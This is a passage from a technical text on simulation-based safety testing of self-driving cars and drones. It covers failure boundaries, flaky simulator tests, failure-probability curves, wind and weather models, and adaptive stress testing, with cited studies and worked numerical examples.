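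For simple traffic situations, part of the boundary follows from physics. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, consider a car that has to cross or join a road where other traffic has priority. One vehicle approaches on that road at the speed limit $v_l$, and another stands still just past the junction. The two factors are the distance $x_a$ from the approaching vehicle to the point where the paths meet, and the distance $x_f$ from that point to the stationary vehicle. The car can go first safely only if

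$$x_a \ge v_l\,T \quad\text{and}\quad x_f \ge B$$

where $T$ is the time it needs to reach the meeting point while accelerating, and $B$ is the distance it then needs to stop. Take a car that needs 3 seconds to get there and 8 metres to stop, on a road with a limit of 15 metres per second. The approaching vehicle must be at least 45 metres away and the stationary one at least 8 metres past the junction. If either distance is shorter, the car has to wait.

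This calculation gives the physical limit of what any driver of that car could do. The software has its own boundary and may fail well inside that limit.

### When easier tests fail

Bisection finds the only boundary if the outcome changes just once along the range. That seems a safe assumption at the junction, because any manoeuvre that works with 45 metres and 8 metres also works with more room. Li and colleagues call driving software "rational" if, whenever it passes a hard case, it also passes all the easier ones. They tested eight open autopilots on merging, changing lanes, and crossing junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. Four were modular systems, with separate parts for tasks such as perception and planning: Apollo, Autoware, and the ones supplied with the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. The other four, InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, were end-to-end AI systems, in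 which a trained network handles most of the steps from sensor data to driving.

All four AI autopilots crashed or broke a safety rule in some cases that were easier than ones they had passed. Each did so in one or two of the four situations, in 1.7 to 7.3 percent of test cases. Among the modular systems, only Apollo did so, in 3.9 percent of lane-change tests. Apollo also waited needlessly in 12.7 percent of merging tests. Five of the eight autopilots therefore failed to be rational, whether or not needless waiting is counted as a failure.

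In another merging test, LMDrive pulled out safely ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When Li and colleagues added a second vehicle 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The second vehicle should have made no difference, because LMDrive could still have merged ahead of the first.

A more common failure in these tests also makes bisection unreliable. An autopilot waits when the approaching vehicle is very close, and crosses safely ahead of it when it is far away. At distances in between, the autopilot may overestimate how fast its own car can get across, and go when it should wait. All eight systems did this in at least two of the four situations. The highest rate was 71.5 percent of test cases, for Transfuser at junctions with yield signs. An engineer who tested only a very short distance and a very long one would see two safe results and have no reason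 to test the distances between them.

The canyon search could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the flight software switches to a strong-wind mode at 7 m/s, and gusts between 5.8 and 6.9 m/s upset the tracking but are too weak to trigger the switch. The first run in the table, at exactly 7 m/s, passes. Bisection then moves upwards and never tries a weaker gust, so the engineer reports that the drone is safe up to about 8 m/s. A coarse sweep avoids this mistake. Testing every half metre per second between 4 and 10 takes 11 runs, two of which fall in the bad band, and the engineer can then bisect at each change of outcome. A narrower band could still lie between two test points and be missed. The timing of a sensor fault is especially likely to need a sweep, because a fault may matter only if it overlaps with a difficult moment.

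Starting a test partway through can also move the boundary. Li and colleagues found that Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when the test began at that speed than when the car was already braking from 30. For Autoware the difference was 22 metres. Seven of the eight autopilots braked inconsistently in this way, and all eight accelerated inconsistently. An engineer who shortens a seed scenario should therefore check that its boundary matches that of the full run.

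### Flaky tests

A single run may also give the wrong answer. A flaky test is one whose result differs between runs with the same inputs. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common these tests are. They call a test "hard flaky" if it passes in some runs and fails in others, and "soft flaky" if its safety margin varies. If repeated runs of a test give margins $f_1$ to $f_n$, its soft flakiness is

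$$\max(f_1,\ldots,f_n) - \min(f_1,\ldots,f_n)$$

and the test is hard flaky if some of those margins fall on each side of the pass mark.

They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four combinations of simulator and driving software, and 100 for a fifth, slower one, and ran every test 10 times. In most combinations, they judged the car on whether it kept to its lane, stayed clear of other vehicles, stayed clear of fixed objects and reached its destination. The figures below are for whichever requirement gave the least consistent results.

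| Simulator and driving software | Hard flaky tests |
|---|---|
| CARLA with its built-in controller | 16% |
| CARLA with Pylot, a modular system | 6% |
| CARLA with Transfuser, an end-to-end system | 40% |
| BeamNG with its built-in AI driver | 74% |
| BeamNG with the same driver, keeping its lane on an empty road | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, so the rate depends heavily on what the test contains. Other traffic gives small differences more chances to grow.

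Simulator breakdowns don't explain most of the flaky tests that Amini and colleagues examined. They watched all the reruns of 40 flaky tests from the first two combinations, and in 28 of the tests the runs were ordinary driving that turned out slightly differently. In one of these, the car just missed a bicycle in one run and hit it in another. A developer would want to know about that crash even though it doesn't happen every time. In 11 other tests, the car or the surrounding traffic became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. Only one test contained something physically impossible, when the streets disappeared from under the car.

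Running each test once misses many such failures. When Amini and colleagues ran each test of Pylot once, the car came too close to another vehicle in 19 tests, compared with 66 when they ran each test 10 times and kept the worst result. They trained classifiers to predict from a single run which tests would give varying results, so that only those would need repeating. On the three combinations they tried, the classifiers' F1 scores, which reflect both missed flaky tests and false alarms, ranged from 82 to 96 percent.

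In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) found a similar problem in a standard set of CARLA tests. They ran 128 scenarios 10 times each with fixed driving software, and in 40 of them (31 percent) the number of safety violations varied between runs. At one four-way stop, the car sometimes crossed safely, sometimes hit another car and sometimes got stuck facing it. In another scenario, the car drove through a street barrier every time, but CARLA reported anywhere from zero to five collisions because its collision counting was faulty. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a different driver, none of 200 scenarios gave varying results. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking for flakiness before an experiment by running at least 30 scenarios at least 10 times each.

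*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that the team found 1 to 5 percent of tests to be flaky and left them out of its dataset. This makes sense for training a classifier on clean labels, but it is a poor policy for finding a boundary, because tests close to the boundary are the ones where a small disturbance can change the outcome. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another approach, which is to run the same test in two simulators and trust the result more if they agree.

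### A boundary as a probability

Flaky results can badly mislead bisection because it never rechecks a range it has ruled out. If the drone loses the person in 80 percent of runs at 8.5 m/s, run 2 in the table had a one in five chance of passing. If it had passed, the search would have moved to the range between 8.5 and 10 m/s and reported a boundary that was too high.

When runs vary, the engineer has to choose a probability of failure and find the setting at which the drone reaches it. The usual choice is one half. Suppose the engineer looks for the clearance boundary by flying the canyon scenario 30 times at each of five gust speeds. The drone comes within 1.5 metres of a branch in 2 runs at 11 m/s, 6 at 11.5, 16 at 12, 25 at 12.5 and 29 at 13. A logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, fits such results well:

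$$P(\text{fail} \mid g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(g - g^*)}}$$

Here $g$ is the gust speed and $k$ sets how steeply the curve rises. When $g = g^*$, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so $g^*$ is the boundary. For these invented results, the best fit has $g^* = 11.95$ m/s and $k = 3.0$, with a 95 percent interval for the boundary of roughly 11.8 to 12.1 m/s.

The drone fails half the time at 11.95 m/s, so that speed should not go into the operating manual as a wind limit. The same curve puts a 5 percent chance of failure at about 11 m/s. The one-half point is still useful for comparing two versions of the software, because it can be estimated more precisely than any other point from a given number of runs. Estimates of much smaller probabilities depend on the far end of the curve, where there are few failures to fit and the true shape may not be logistic. The formula also assumes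 that a stronger gust always makes failure more likely, so the fitted curve will not show a cluster of failures in gentle wind.

### Failure-boundary profiles

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) uses this kind of curve to test seven driving systems in CARLA. Each of its seven scenario families changes one measured factor and keeps the rest of the scene the same. The scenarios in a family differ in the same controlled way as counterfactual variants, although they were not derived from a particular failed test.

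In the main family of scenarios, two parked cars leave a corridor that narrows over 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. The test car is 1.84 metres wide. Bulat and colleagues allow for mirrors and some clearance on each side, so they class any corridor under 2.30 metres as blocked, which covers the four narrowest. The car should drive through the other eight without touching anything.

They fit two curves for each system, one for commitment, the probability that the car attempts the corridor, and one for competence, the probability that it gets through without contact. Each boundary is the corridor width at which the fitted curve crosses one half. If every run passes above some width and every run fails below it, they report the two neighbouring widths between which the result changed instead of fitting a curve. To get an interval, they repeatedly resample the runs at each width and refit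 the curve. This analysis is necessary even with a fixed random seed, because five runs of one variant with the same seed produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision and differed after it.

The gap between the curves shows the corridor widths that a car attempts but can't pass through cleanly. TFv6, which drives from camera, lidar and radar data, has almost no gap, with a commitment boundary of 2.82 metres and a competence boundary of 2.84. HiP-AD, which drives from six cameras, attempts corridors down to 2.19 metres but gets through cleanly only from 2.51. BridgeDrive and SimLingo attempt every width, even the fully closed corridor, but need 2.90 and 3.38 metres respectively to pass without contact. BridgeDrive pushed one of the parked cars up to 55 metres.

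CARLA's usual driving score does not reliably punish this. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for violations, so a car that shoves its way through can gain more from finishing the route than it loses for the collision. Bulat and colleagues therefore introduced decision accuracy, which gives equal weight to passages that are possible and ones that are not:

$$DA = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}) + P(\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked})\big)$$

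A car that never moves scores 0.50, and one that always goes scores at most 0.50. The last column below averages the corridor with two families in which the car turns left across oncoming traffic and must sometimes wait.

| Driver | Stops in 12 blocked-corridor runs | Mean driving score in those runs | Decision accuracy, three families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 12 | 37.8 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 39.1 | 0.60 |
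| PlanT 2.0 (first version) | 3 | 44.0 | 0.56 |
| TF++ | 12 | 40.6 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 39.2 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 0 | 52.2 | 0.28 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 36.1 | 0.26 |

SimLingo and BridgeDrive both hit the obstacle in every blocked run, yet SimLingo got the highest driving score and BridgeDrive the lowest. The score therefore does not always reward driving into the obstacle, but it is not a reliable way to distinguish a sensible stop from a crash. The expert, a hand-written program that gets exact data from the simulator, has the highest decision accuracy, though its 95 percent interval of 0.67 to 0.81 slightly overlaps the 0.53 to 0.68 for TFv6. Four of the learned systems scored below a car that never moves.

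Most of the learned systems did worst at waiting. Each faced 29 gaps in the oncoming traffic that were too short to use. The expert waited at 13 of them, TFv6 at 6, BridgeDrive at 3 and the others at none. TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo also collided at long gaps as well as short ones, so the left-turn results were far from monotone. When the speed of the traffic varied, the interval around BridgeDrive's competence boundary ran from 4.18 to 8.19 seconds, which is too wide to be much use.

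A boundary measured in one scene may not hold in another. SimLingo needed the widest corridor of any system between the parked cars, but between a vending machine and street barriers it got through a 2.44-metre corridor, narrower than any other system managed. When a vending machine and two bins stood at the roadside, TFv6 did not go past in 20 of 36 runs. These failures began with the easiest variants, where nothing stuck out into the lane, and it passed cleanly in every run only at the hardest setting. It seems to have been reacting to the clutter rather than the amount of road left, so an engineer who measured its boundary by the remaining road width would have measured the wrong factor.

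### How the variants get their labels

Measuring decision accuracy requires knowing the right answer for each variant. Bulat and colleagues label the variants from measurements rather than by whether the expert can pass. The expert can fail even when passing is possible. In a family where a vending machine stuck out into the lane, the expert hit it in all 36 runs, although there was always at least 2.32 metres of free road and HiP-AD got through cleanly in 20 of its 36 runs.

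Their pipeline starts with a request in ordinary language specifying what to vary, over what range, and what to keep the same. A planner turns this into a formal plan, and a solver places the objects and measures the result to within 5 millimetres. The solver also uses bisection, but to calculate where a passage becomes too narrow, before anyone has driven it. It then adds more variants around that point. Finally, the pipeline places each object in the simulator to check that it stays where it was put. Of 23 objects proposed for one family, seven passed every earlier check but then tipped over, rolled away or sank through the road in the simulator.

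Traffic needs a different check because nobody knows in advance when each car will arrive. After the runs, the pipeline measures the gaps that occurred and compares them with the time the tested car needs to cross from a standstill, plus half a second. The half second and the 2.30 metre limit for the corridor are both choices. In three runs, PlanT 2.0 drove through a 2.07 metre corridor, which counts as blocked under that limit, without touching anything. When Bulat and colleagues tried other values for both limits, the expert and TFv6 still ranked highest and SimLingo and BridgeDrive lowest, but the order in the middle changed.

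The same method can show how an update has changed the software's behaviour. Bulat and colleagues tested a warehouse robot on three families of narrowing gaps, then retrained its entire navigation network on examples from two of them. The retrained robot passed cleanly through every wide-enough gap in all three families, and its decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50. But it no longer stopped for anything. In the family left out of the training, the old version had stopped in all 15 runs at blocked gaps, while the new one drove into the obstacle in all 15. Testing only passable gaps would have missed this failure.

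The main weakness is that each variant gets only three runs, which is few for estimating a probability, and many of the intervals overlap. Even with three runs per variant, testing all seven driving systems takes about 220 hours on one graphics processor.

### Aiming for crashes that a better driver would avoid

Making a scenario harsher eventually produces a crash that no driver could prevent. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 accidents generated by the tool AV-Fuzzer, in which other vehicles were to blame for 151. The useful tests lie between the limit of what the software can handle and the limit of what is physically possible, where a crash is avoidable but the software doesn't avoid it. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that aims for this range.

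ScenePilot controls another vehicle near the ego vehicle and learns by trial and error how to drive it. Two numbers guide the learning at every moment. One is a network's estimate of how likely the ego vehicle is to crash. The other, $\sigma$, measures whether a crash is still avoidable, and it starts from the shortest distance in which the vehicles could stop. For two cars heading towards each other at speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$, with maximum braking rates $a_1$ and $a_2$, that distance is

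$$d = \frac{v_1^2}{2a_1} + \frac{v_2^2}{2a_2}$$

Two cars each travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared have a combined stopping distance of 30 metres. If they are closer than that, braking alone can't prevent a crash, but swerving might, so $\sigma$ also allows for how far they could move sideways in the time left. A negative $\sigma$ means the crash is unavoidable.

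The generator learns to increase the risk of a crash while $\sigma$ is above a threshold, and to restore the chance of escape when $\sigma$ is below the threshold or about to fall below it. Ruan and colleagues vary the threshold during training so that the generator produces tests at different distances from the physical limit.

The ScenePilot paper compares its generator with seven others on eight kinds of traffic situation in CARLA, using three simple learned drivers. ScenePilot's scenarios ended in a collision 89.3 percent of the time, against 83.1 percent for ChatScene, the next best. They also contained fewer moments, before the last 0.8 seconds, when a crash was already unavoidable. In scenarios where another vehicle ran a red light, combining the risk estimate with the physical limit raised the collision rate to 93 percent, from 37 percent with only the risk estimate and 75 percent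 with only the physical limit.

These rates are high in large part because the drivers received only four numbers about their surroundings, including a yes-or-no signal for a vehicle ahead. Ruan and colleagues also used ScenePilot to generate 100 left-turn scenarios against CARLA's built-in autopilot, then replayed them with other driving software, including Transfuser. The autopilot crashed in 11 percent and Transfuser in 16 percent, far below the headline figure but above the 9 and 4 percent for scenarios from KING, an older generator.

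The scenarios were also useful for training. One of the simple drivers crashed in 85.4 percent of test scenes on routes kept out of its training. After further training on ScenePilot's scenarios, it crashed in 7.2 percent, compared with 13.4 percent after training on ChatScene's. ChatScene's scenarios worked better for the two situations with an obstacle in the road.

ScenePilot does not measure where the boundary is. The vehicle it controls can change course and speed throughout a run, so the engineer can't attribute a crash to one setting, as they could with a counterfactual variant. But a crash from this band would make a good seed scenario because it is avoidable. The engineer can replay that vehicle's path with a slightly lower speed or a later turn to find out how much easier the situation has to be before the software avoids the crash.

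## Stronger disturbances: wind, weather and sensing noise

So far, a stronger gust has meant one with a higher peak. A gust can also be harder to fly through if it lasts longer, builds up faster, blows in a worse direction or arrives at a worse moment. In the canyon scenario, the gust peaks at 10 m/s, blows towards the left wall and lasts from 95 to 101 seconds, just after the person turns under the pines. Each row of this table changes one of those properties. The values are again invented.

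| Change to the gust | New value | What the variant tests |
|---|---|---|
| Higher peak | 13 m/s | Whether the motors have enough thrust to hold position |
| Longer duration | Ends at 107 s | Whether the drone can find the person again after 12 s of disturbance |
| Faster onset | Reaches its peak in 0.5 s instead of 2 s | How quickly the autopilot reacts |
| Worse direction | Downwards, from the canyon rim | Whether the drone can stay above the lower branches |
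| Worse timing | Starts at 90 s, as the person turns | Whether the autopilot can turn and resist the wind at once |

Drag grows with the square of the air's speed past the drone, so a hovering drone has to resist 69 percent more force in a 13 m/s wind than in a 10 m/s wind. The last row makes two changes, because a gust that starts at 90 seconds also begins before the satellite outage instead of during it. To test the turn alone, the engineer should also move the outage five seconds earlier.

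The worst wind direction for a drone can depend on its control software. In *Improving Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Robustness Using Robust Control in Aerial Robotics* (2025), a real drone flew between three waypoints, past a machine blowing air at 7.2 m/s. With one controller, it strayed by up to 0.4 metres directly in front of the machine and by less when it crossed the airflow diagonally. With another, it strayed by up to 0.75 metres in front of the machine and 0.9 metres on the diagonal. The paper attributes the first controller's smaller deviation on the diagonal partly to slower air, so direction was not the only difference.

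Timing also matters for fixed-wing drones. Iscan and Temiz (2026) argue in *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* that conventional autopilots adapt poorly when a strong crosswind coincides with a sharp turn. They added a learned supervisor that adjusts the autopilot's commands, and the average path error in simulation fell from 339 to 45 metres. Most of that reduction came from scenarios where the autopilot alone had done worst.

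### Uniform wind and a sweep of wind speeds

Common drone simulators offer only simple wind models. Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser (2024), in *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS*, note that Gazebo and AirSim can apply a constant wind in one direction or turbulence from a statistical model. Neither option includes the effect of buildings or terrain on the wind.

A constant wind is easy to vary between tests because it has only a speed and a direction. DroneReqValidator, the 2023 platform that Agrawal and colleagues used for the beach rehearsal, can do this automatically. The user sets a maximum wind speed, and the platform makes copies of the test with speeds that rise exponentially towards it. In one demonstration, a simulated drone flew in a circle at 6, 9 and 13 m/s in still air, with further flights in winds of 10 and 18 m/s. The platform plots the paths so the engineer can see how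 much each combination of flight speed and wind distorts the circle.

For the beach mission, a flight in a 23 mph (10.3 m/s) wind passed, and one at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) failed when the wind blew the drone into the lake. The boundary for that mission lies between those speeds. Exponential steps quickly find a boundary's rough location, but they are farthest apart at high wind speeds, where failures are most likely, so the engineer should follow them with bisection.

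### Statistical turbulence

Real wind fluctuates, and the usual way to imitate this is the Dryden model, which turns a stream of random numbers into smoothly varying gusts. Engineers add these to a steady wind, as *Guiding vector field-based guidance under wind disturbances applied to a tailsitter UAV* (2026) does, following a US military handbook. Nguyen, Kotala and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing*, use a simplified version:

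$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \sigma\sqrt{2\alpha}\;w_t, \qquad \alpha = \frac{V\,\Delta t}{L}$$

$x_t$ is how far the wind departs from its average at step $t$, and $w_t$ is a new random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. $V$ is the drone's nominal airspeed, $\Delta t$ is the time step, and $L$ represents the size of the eddies. Each value keeps most of the previous one, so gusts build and fade gradually. With $V$ at 5 m/s and $L$ at 50 metres, a gust fades over about 10 seconds. The strength of the gusts depends on $\sigma$.

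This form suits counterfactual variants. If the engineer reuses the same random draws and raises $\sigma$ by 30 percent, every gust arrives at the same time as before and is 30 percent stronger. Gust duration is harder to vary alone, because changing $L$ reshapes the whole sequence.

### Wind computed around buildings

Neither a constant wind nor Dryden turbulence changes when the drone flies behind a wall. Zhang and Agrawal (2024), in *DroneWiS*, add this effect to DroneReqValidator in three steps:

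1. Divide a three-dimensional model of the site into cubes one metre across, and mark each cube as solid or open by checking whether anything blocks the line between its opposite faces.
2. Pass the result to OpenFOAM, a program that computes how air flows around solid objects, along with the wind's speed, direction and type.
3. Store the computed wind for every open cube, and during the flight look up the value at the drone's position and apply it as a force.

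The second step is slow, but it happens before the flight, so the simulation itself can still run at normal speed.

Zhang and Agrawal recreated an accident that an operator reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2022. A drone took off between two buildings of different heights, which sheltered it from the wind. When it rose above that shelter, the wind blew it off course and it crashed. In their simulation, with a 20 m/s wind, the drone climbed with little difficulty until it was level with the rooftops, then flew chaotically downwind. With AirSim's uniform wind, the drone drifted in a smooth curve from takeoff, without the sudden onset of wind that caused the accident.

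Zhang and Agrawal also flew a drone in a circle around a tower, in a 10 m/s wind with 30 percent fluctuation. The computed wind split around the tower and pushed the drone farther off its path on the other side, which did not happen in AirSim. These comparisons show that the choice of wind model changes the result, but not that the computed wind is accurate, because Zhang and Agrawal compared it with another simulation and not with site measurements.

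Computed wind is tied to places and not to times, so a variant with a slower climb also has a later and gentler onset.

To make a city flight harder, moving the route closer to a building corner may work better than raising the average wind speed. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Wind Effects on UAV Operations in Building-Dense Low-Altitude Airspace*, computed the wind over Shanghai and Beijing from 16 directions, at heights of 60 to 340 metres. From each point, they simulated short flights with and without the wind, keeping the headings and random displacements the same so that only the wind differed. Over each city as a whole, the wind hardly changed the typical flight's exposure to buildings and terrain. Large changes occurred at low altitude in a small number of places, mainly where the drone already had little room and where the wind varied sharply from one spot to the next.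 Average wind speed mattered less. However, the grid's 20-metre cells are far too coarse to show the gaps between trees in a canyon.

Flight tests have mostly used simpler wind. *WAND* (2026) presents software for navigating drones through dense obstacles and tests it on a real drone in wind from fixed and hand-held fans. It leaves systematic testing in wind that varies from place to place for future work.

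### Rain, fog, snow and slippery roads

Bad weather affects a car in two ways: it degrades what the sensors pick up, and it reduces the tyres' grip. On a level road, a car travelling at speed $v$ needs a braking distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the friction between tyres and road. Take 0.8 as a value for dry asphalt and 0.2 for packed snow. At 15 metres per second, the braking distance rises from 14 to 57 metres. If a simulator draws snow in the camera images but leaves $\mu$ at 0.8, the test covers only the first effect. If it changes both, the engineer should also run each change alone, to learn whether the car noticed an obstacle too late or couldn't stop in time.

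Simulated weather can look right and still be a poor test. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, studied small neural networks that steer a car in CARLA from camera images. They used a standard formula to add fog to clear images. The result looked reasonably like CARLA's own fog, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to it than to CARLA's version, so they gave up on the formula. They also left out rain, because CARLA draws it with a random element that their method could not represent.

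Instead, they took a clear image and a foggy one from the same position on the road and blended them:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

They then calculated the steering error at every strength $s$, without driving the car again. The error was not always largest at full strength. On an urban road, a network trained only in clear conditions had a steering error of 0.69 times the tolerance in full-strength fog, but 1.01 times the tolerance when the fog's strength was 0.41. With a low sun, the error was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60. On a motorway, no intermediate strength produced a larger error than full strength.

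This adds to the evidence that making a test easier can make a vehicle fail, but it is weaker than evidence from driving. Ghalan and colleagues did not drive the car at the intermediate strengths, and a blend of two images may not match real thin fog. The car also left its lane on every lap in full-strength fog and low sun, where the calculation put the error within tolerance, so the calculation misses something about how the car behaves on the road.

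### Adaptive stress testing

A sweep changes one number and keeps it fixed for the whole run. But wind and sensor noise can change at every moment, and the sequences of values that cause a failure may be very rare. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely of these sequences. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in full and applies it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft.

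The method treats the disturbances as a sequence of choices. At each time step, a search program picks a disturbance $x_t$, such as a change in the wind. The simulator then moves the world and the vehicle forward to a new state, $s_{t+1}$. A disturbance model gives the probability $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ of each choice. If $E$ is the set of failure states, such as collisions, and the run ends at time $T$, the objective is

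$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}} \;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

In words, among all the sequences that end in failure, find the most probable. The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect the largest total reward. The reward has three parts:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

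$R_E$ is a fixed bonus for failure. The miss distance $d$ is a safety margin that distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable pass during the search. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so unlikely disturbances greatly reduce the total reward. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure has the largest total reward.

Suppose the canyon wind departs from its average by an independent amount each second, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 m/s. Apart from a constant, a departure of $x$ then costs $x^2/18$. With a failure bonus of 100, three invented sequences compare as follows:

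| Departures over four seconds (m/s) | Result | Cost of the disturbances | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 12 | Hits a branch | 8.00 | 92.00 |
| 0, 5, 5, 5 | Hits a branch | 4.17 | 95.83 |
| 0, 4, 4, 4 | Misses the branch by 0.4 m | 2.67 | −3.07 |

The first two sequences both crash the drone, but the three moderate gusts are $e^{8.00-4.17} \approx 46$ times as likely as the single large one, because squaring penalizes one extreme value more than several moderate ones. The bonus has to be large because without it the second sequence would score −4.17, and the search would return the near miss in the third row instead.

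The accuracy of the result depends on the disturbance model. Real gusts persist from one second to the next, so this calculation underestimates the probability of three in a row. With Dryden turbulence, the search should choose the independent random draws $w_t$, which the formula then converts into wind.

The method doesn't need access to the simulator's internal workings. Lee and colleagues let the search choose random seeds, which the simulator uses to generate disturbances, and replay the same seeds to reproduce a failure. They also describe a version, useful for checking an update, that runs the old and new systems side by side and looks for the most likely sequence in which only the new one fails.

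Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other. This limit holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they acknowledge that it can get stuck on a less likely one. The limit also applies only to individual failure sequences, so thousands of slightly different sequences, each less likely than the most likely one, can still add up to a substantial risk.

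Adaptive stress testing normally begins from an ordinary starting state, so most of the evidence for it doesn't cover variants of a failed test. An engineer could adapt it by starting from the seed scenario and letting the search alter only the gust, which would produce a counterfactual variant and its probability.

### Lidar in the rain

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method from aircraft to cars. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) then applied it to perception, the software that works out where other vehicles are and where they are going. The perception system used lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Raindrops can absorb a pulse, distort the measured distance, or reflect the pulse back, creating a point in the data where there is only air.

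Delecki and colleagues took 123 recorded driving scenes, each 20 seconds long and all in clear weather, and added simulated rain to the lidar data. At each step, the search chose one of three rain rates and a random seed, which determined the points that the rain removed, moved or added. A tracking failure meant the software lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres. A prediction failure meant all five of its most confident forecasts were more than 15 metres from where the vehicle ended up. They did not count errors that the software also made without rain, so each failure can be compared with a clear-weather run of the same scene in which that failure did not occur.

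The main baseline was random search with the same rain model and the same number of attempts, up to 2,000 per scene. The table gives the share of scenes in which each method found a failure.

| Rain and type of failure | Adaptive stress testing | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain (20 to 40 mm per hour), tracking or prediction | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| Lighter rain (5 to 15 mm per hour), tracking or prediction | 31.7% | 22.1% |
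| Lighter rain, prediction only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

Adaptive stress testing has a large advantage over random search in heavy rain and a modest one in lighter rain. But it took 90 minutes per scene, compared with 60 for random search, which might have narrowed the gap with equal time.

The other baseline was an attack that deletes the lidar points a detector relies on most. It found failures in 69.1 percent of scenes, more than either of the other methods. But it removed about 8 percent of the points on the affected vehicle, compared with about 0.04 percent for adaptive stress testing in heavy rain, and its deletions did not follow a weather model. It found no prediction failures, because the software makes no forecast for a vehicle it never detects.

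In one of the failures, the car was waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle beside it began to pull straight ahead. In the simulated rain, the software predicted that this vehicle would turn across the car's path. Such an error might make a car brake hard for no reason, but the experiment could not test this because it replayed recordings and the car never responded. Delecki and colleagues tested only rain, although their weather software can also simulate fog and snow.

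### A commercial truck

The early tests on cars used simple driving software, which fails often. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried the method on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the search added errors to that vehicle's perceived position. The standard deviation of the error along the road was 1 metre plus 2 percent of the distance to the vehicle, or 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres ahead.

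The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random noise. After training, adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs. The learned noise also caused a crash in all 200 runs when the other vehicle cut in 5 metres nearer or farther away.

However, these crashes were very similar and very improbable. Warner and colleagues compared them with crashes from a second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on noise sequences, keeps the 30 percent that bring the truck closest to a crash, and retrains on those. It caused a collision in only 3.1 percent of its 300 runs, but the crashes were more varied and far more likely under the noise model. Adaptive stress testing had also added errors that were not needed to cause the crash. Rewarding likely disturbances therefore does not guarantee that the search will find them.

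The method has spread beyond roads and aircraft. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships.

### The objection that any vehicle can be made to fail

A strong enough wind will bring down any drone, and a car that can't sense its surroundings will eventually hit something. A critic can fairly ask what an engineer learns by confirming this. Lee and colleagues accept that failures "can almost always be reached" in many domains.

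Weighting failures by likelihood puts plausible failures ahead of absurd ones, but the most likely failure of a very safe vehicle may still be too improbable to matter. Engineers should therefore report the probability along with the failure. Probability estimates are least reliable for extreme disturbances, because there are few measurements of them to fit a model to.

Physical limits on a disturbance rule out some failures. Nguyen and colleagues trained a simulated drone to meet a robotic arm on a ship while a second program controlled the wind to make it fail. They capped the wind's speed and smoothed its changes. They also adjusted the turbulence to keep the drone's failure rate near 30 percent, so that the wind could not simply overpower it. In rougher seas than any in training, the drone crashed less often than one trained in random wind. The limits on wind speed and smoothness would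 also suit testing, but adjusting the turbulence to hold the failure rate near 30 percent would hide how good the drone is.

Diffusion-based sampling found nine truck collisions. Warner and colleagues classed four as unavoidable because avoiding them would have required harder braking than the truck could manage. They attributed the other five to the planner.

The remaining answer is to compare the disturbance with the conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to work. Warner and colleagues took their noise model from a sensor specification rather than from measurements, so that each failure would count as failing a stated requirement. But a normal distribution has no maximum, so a 10-metre error is very unlikely but still possible. The specification therefore also needs a cap on the error.

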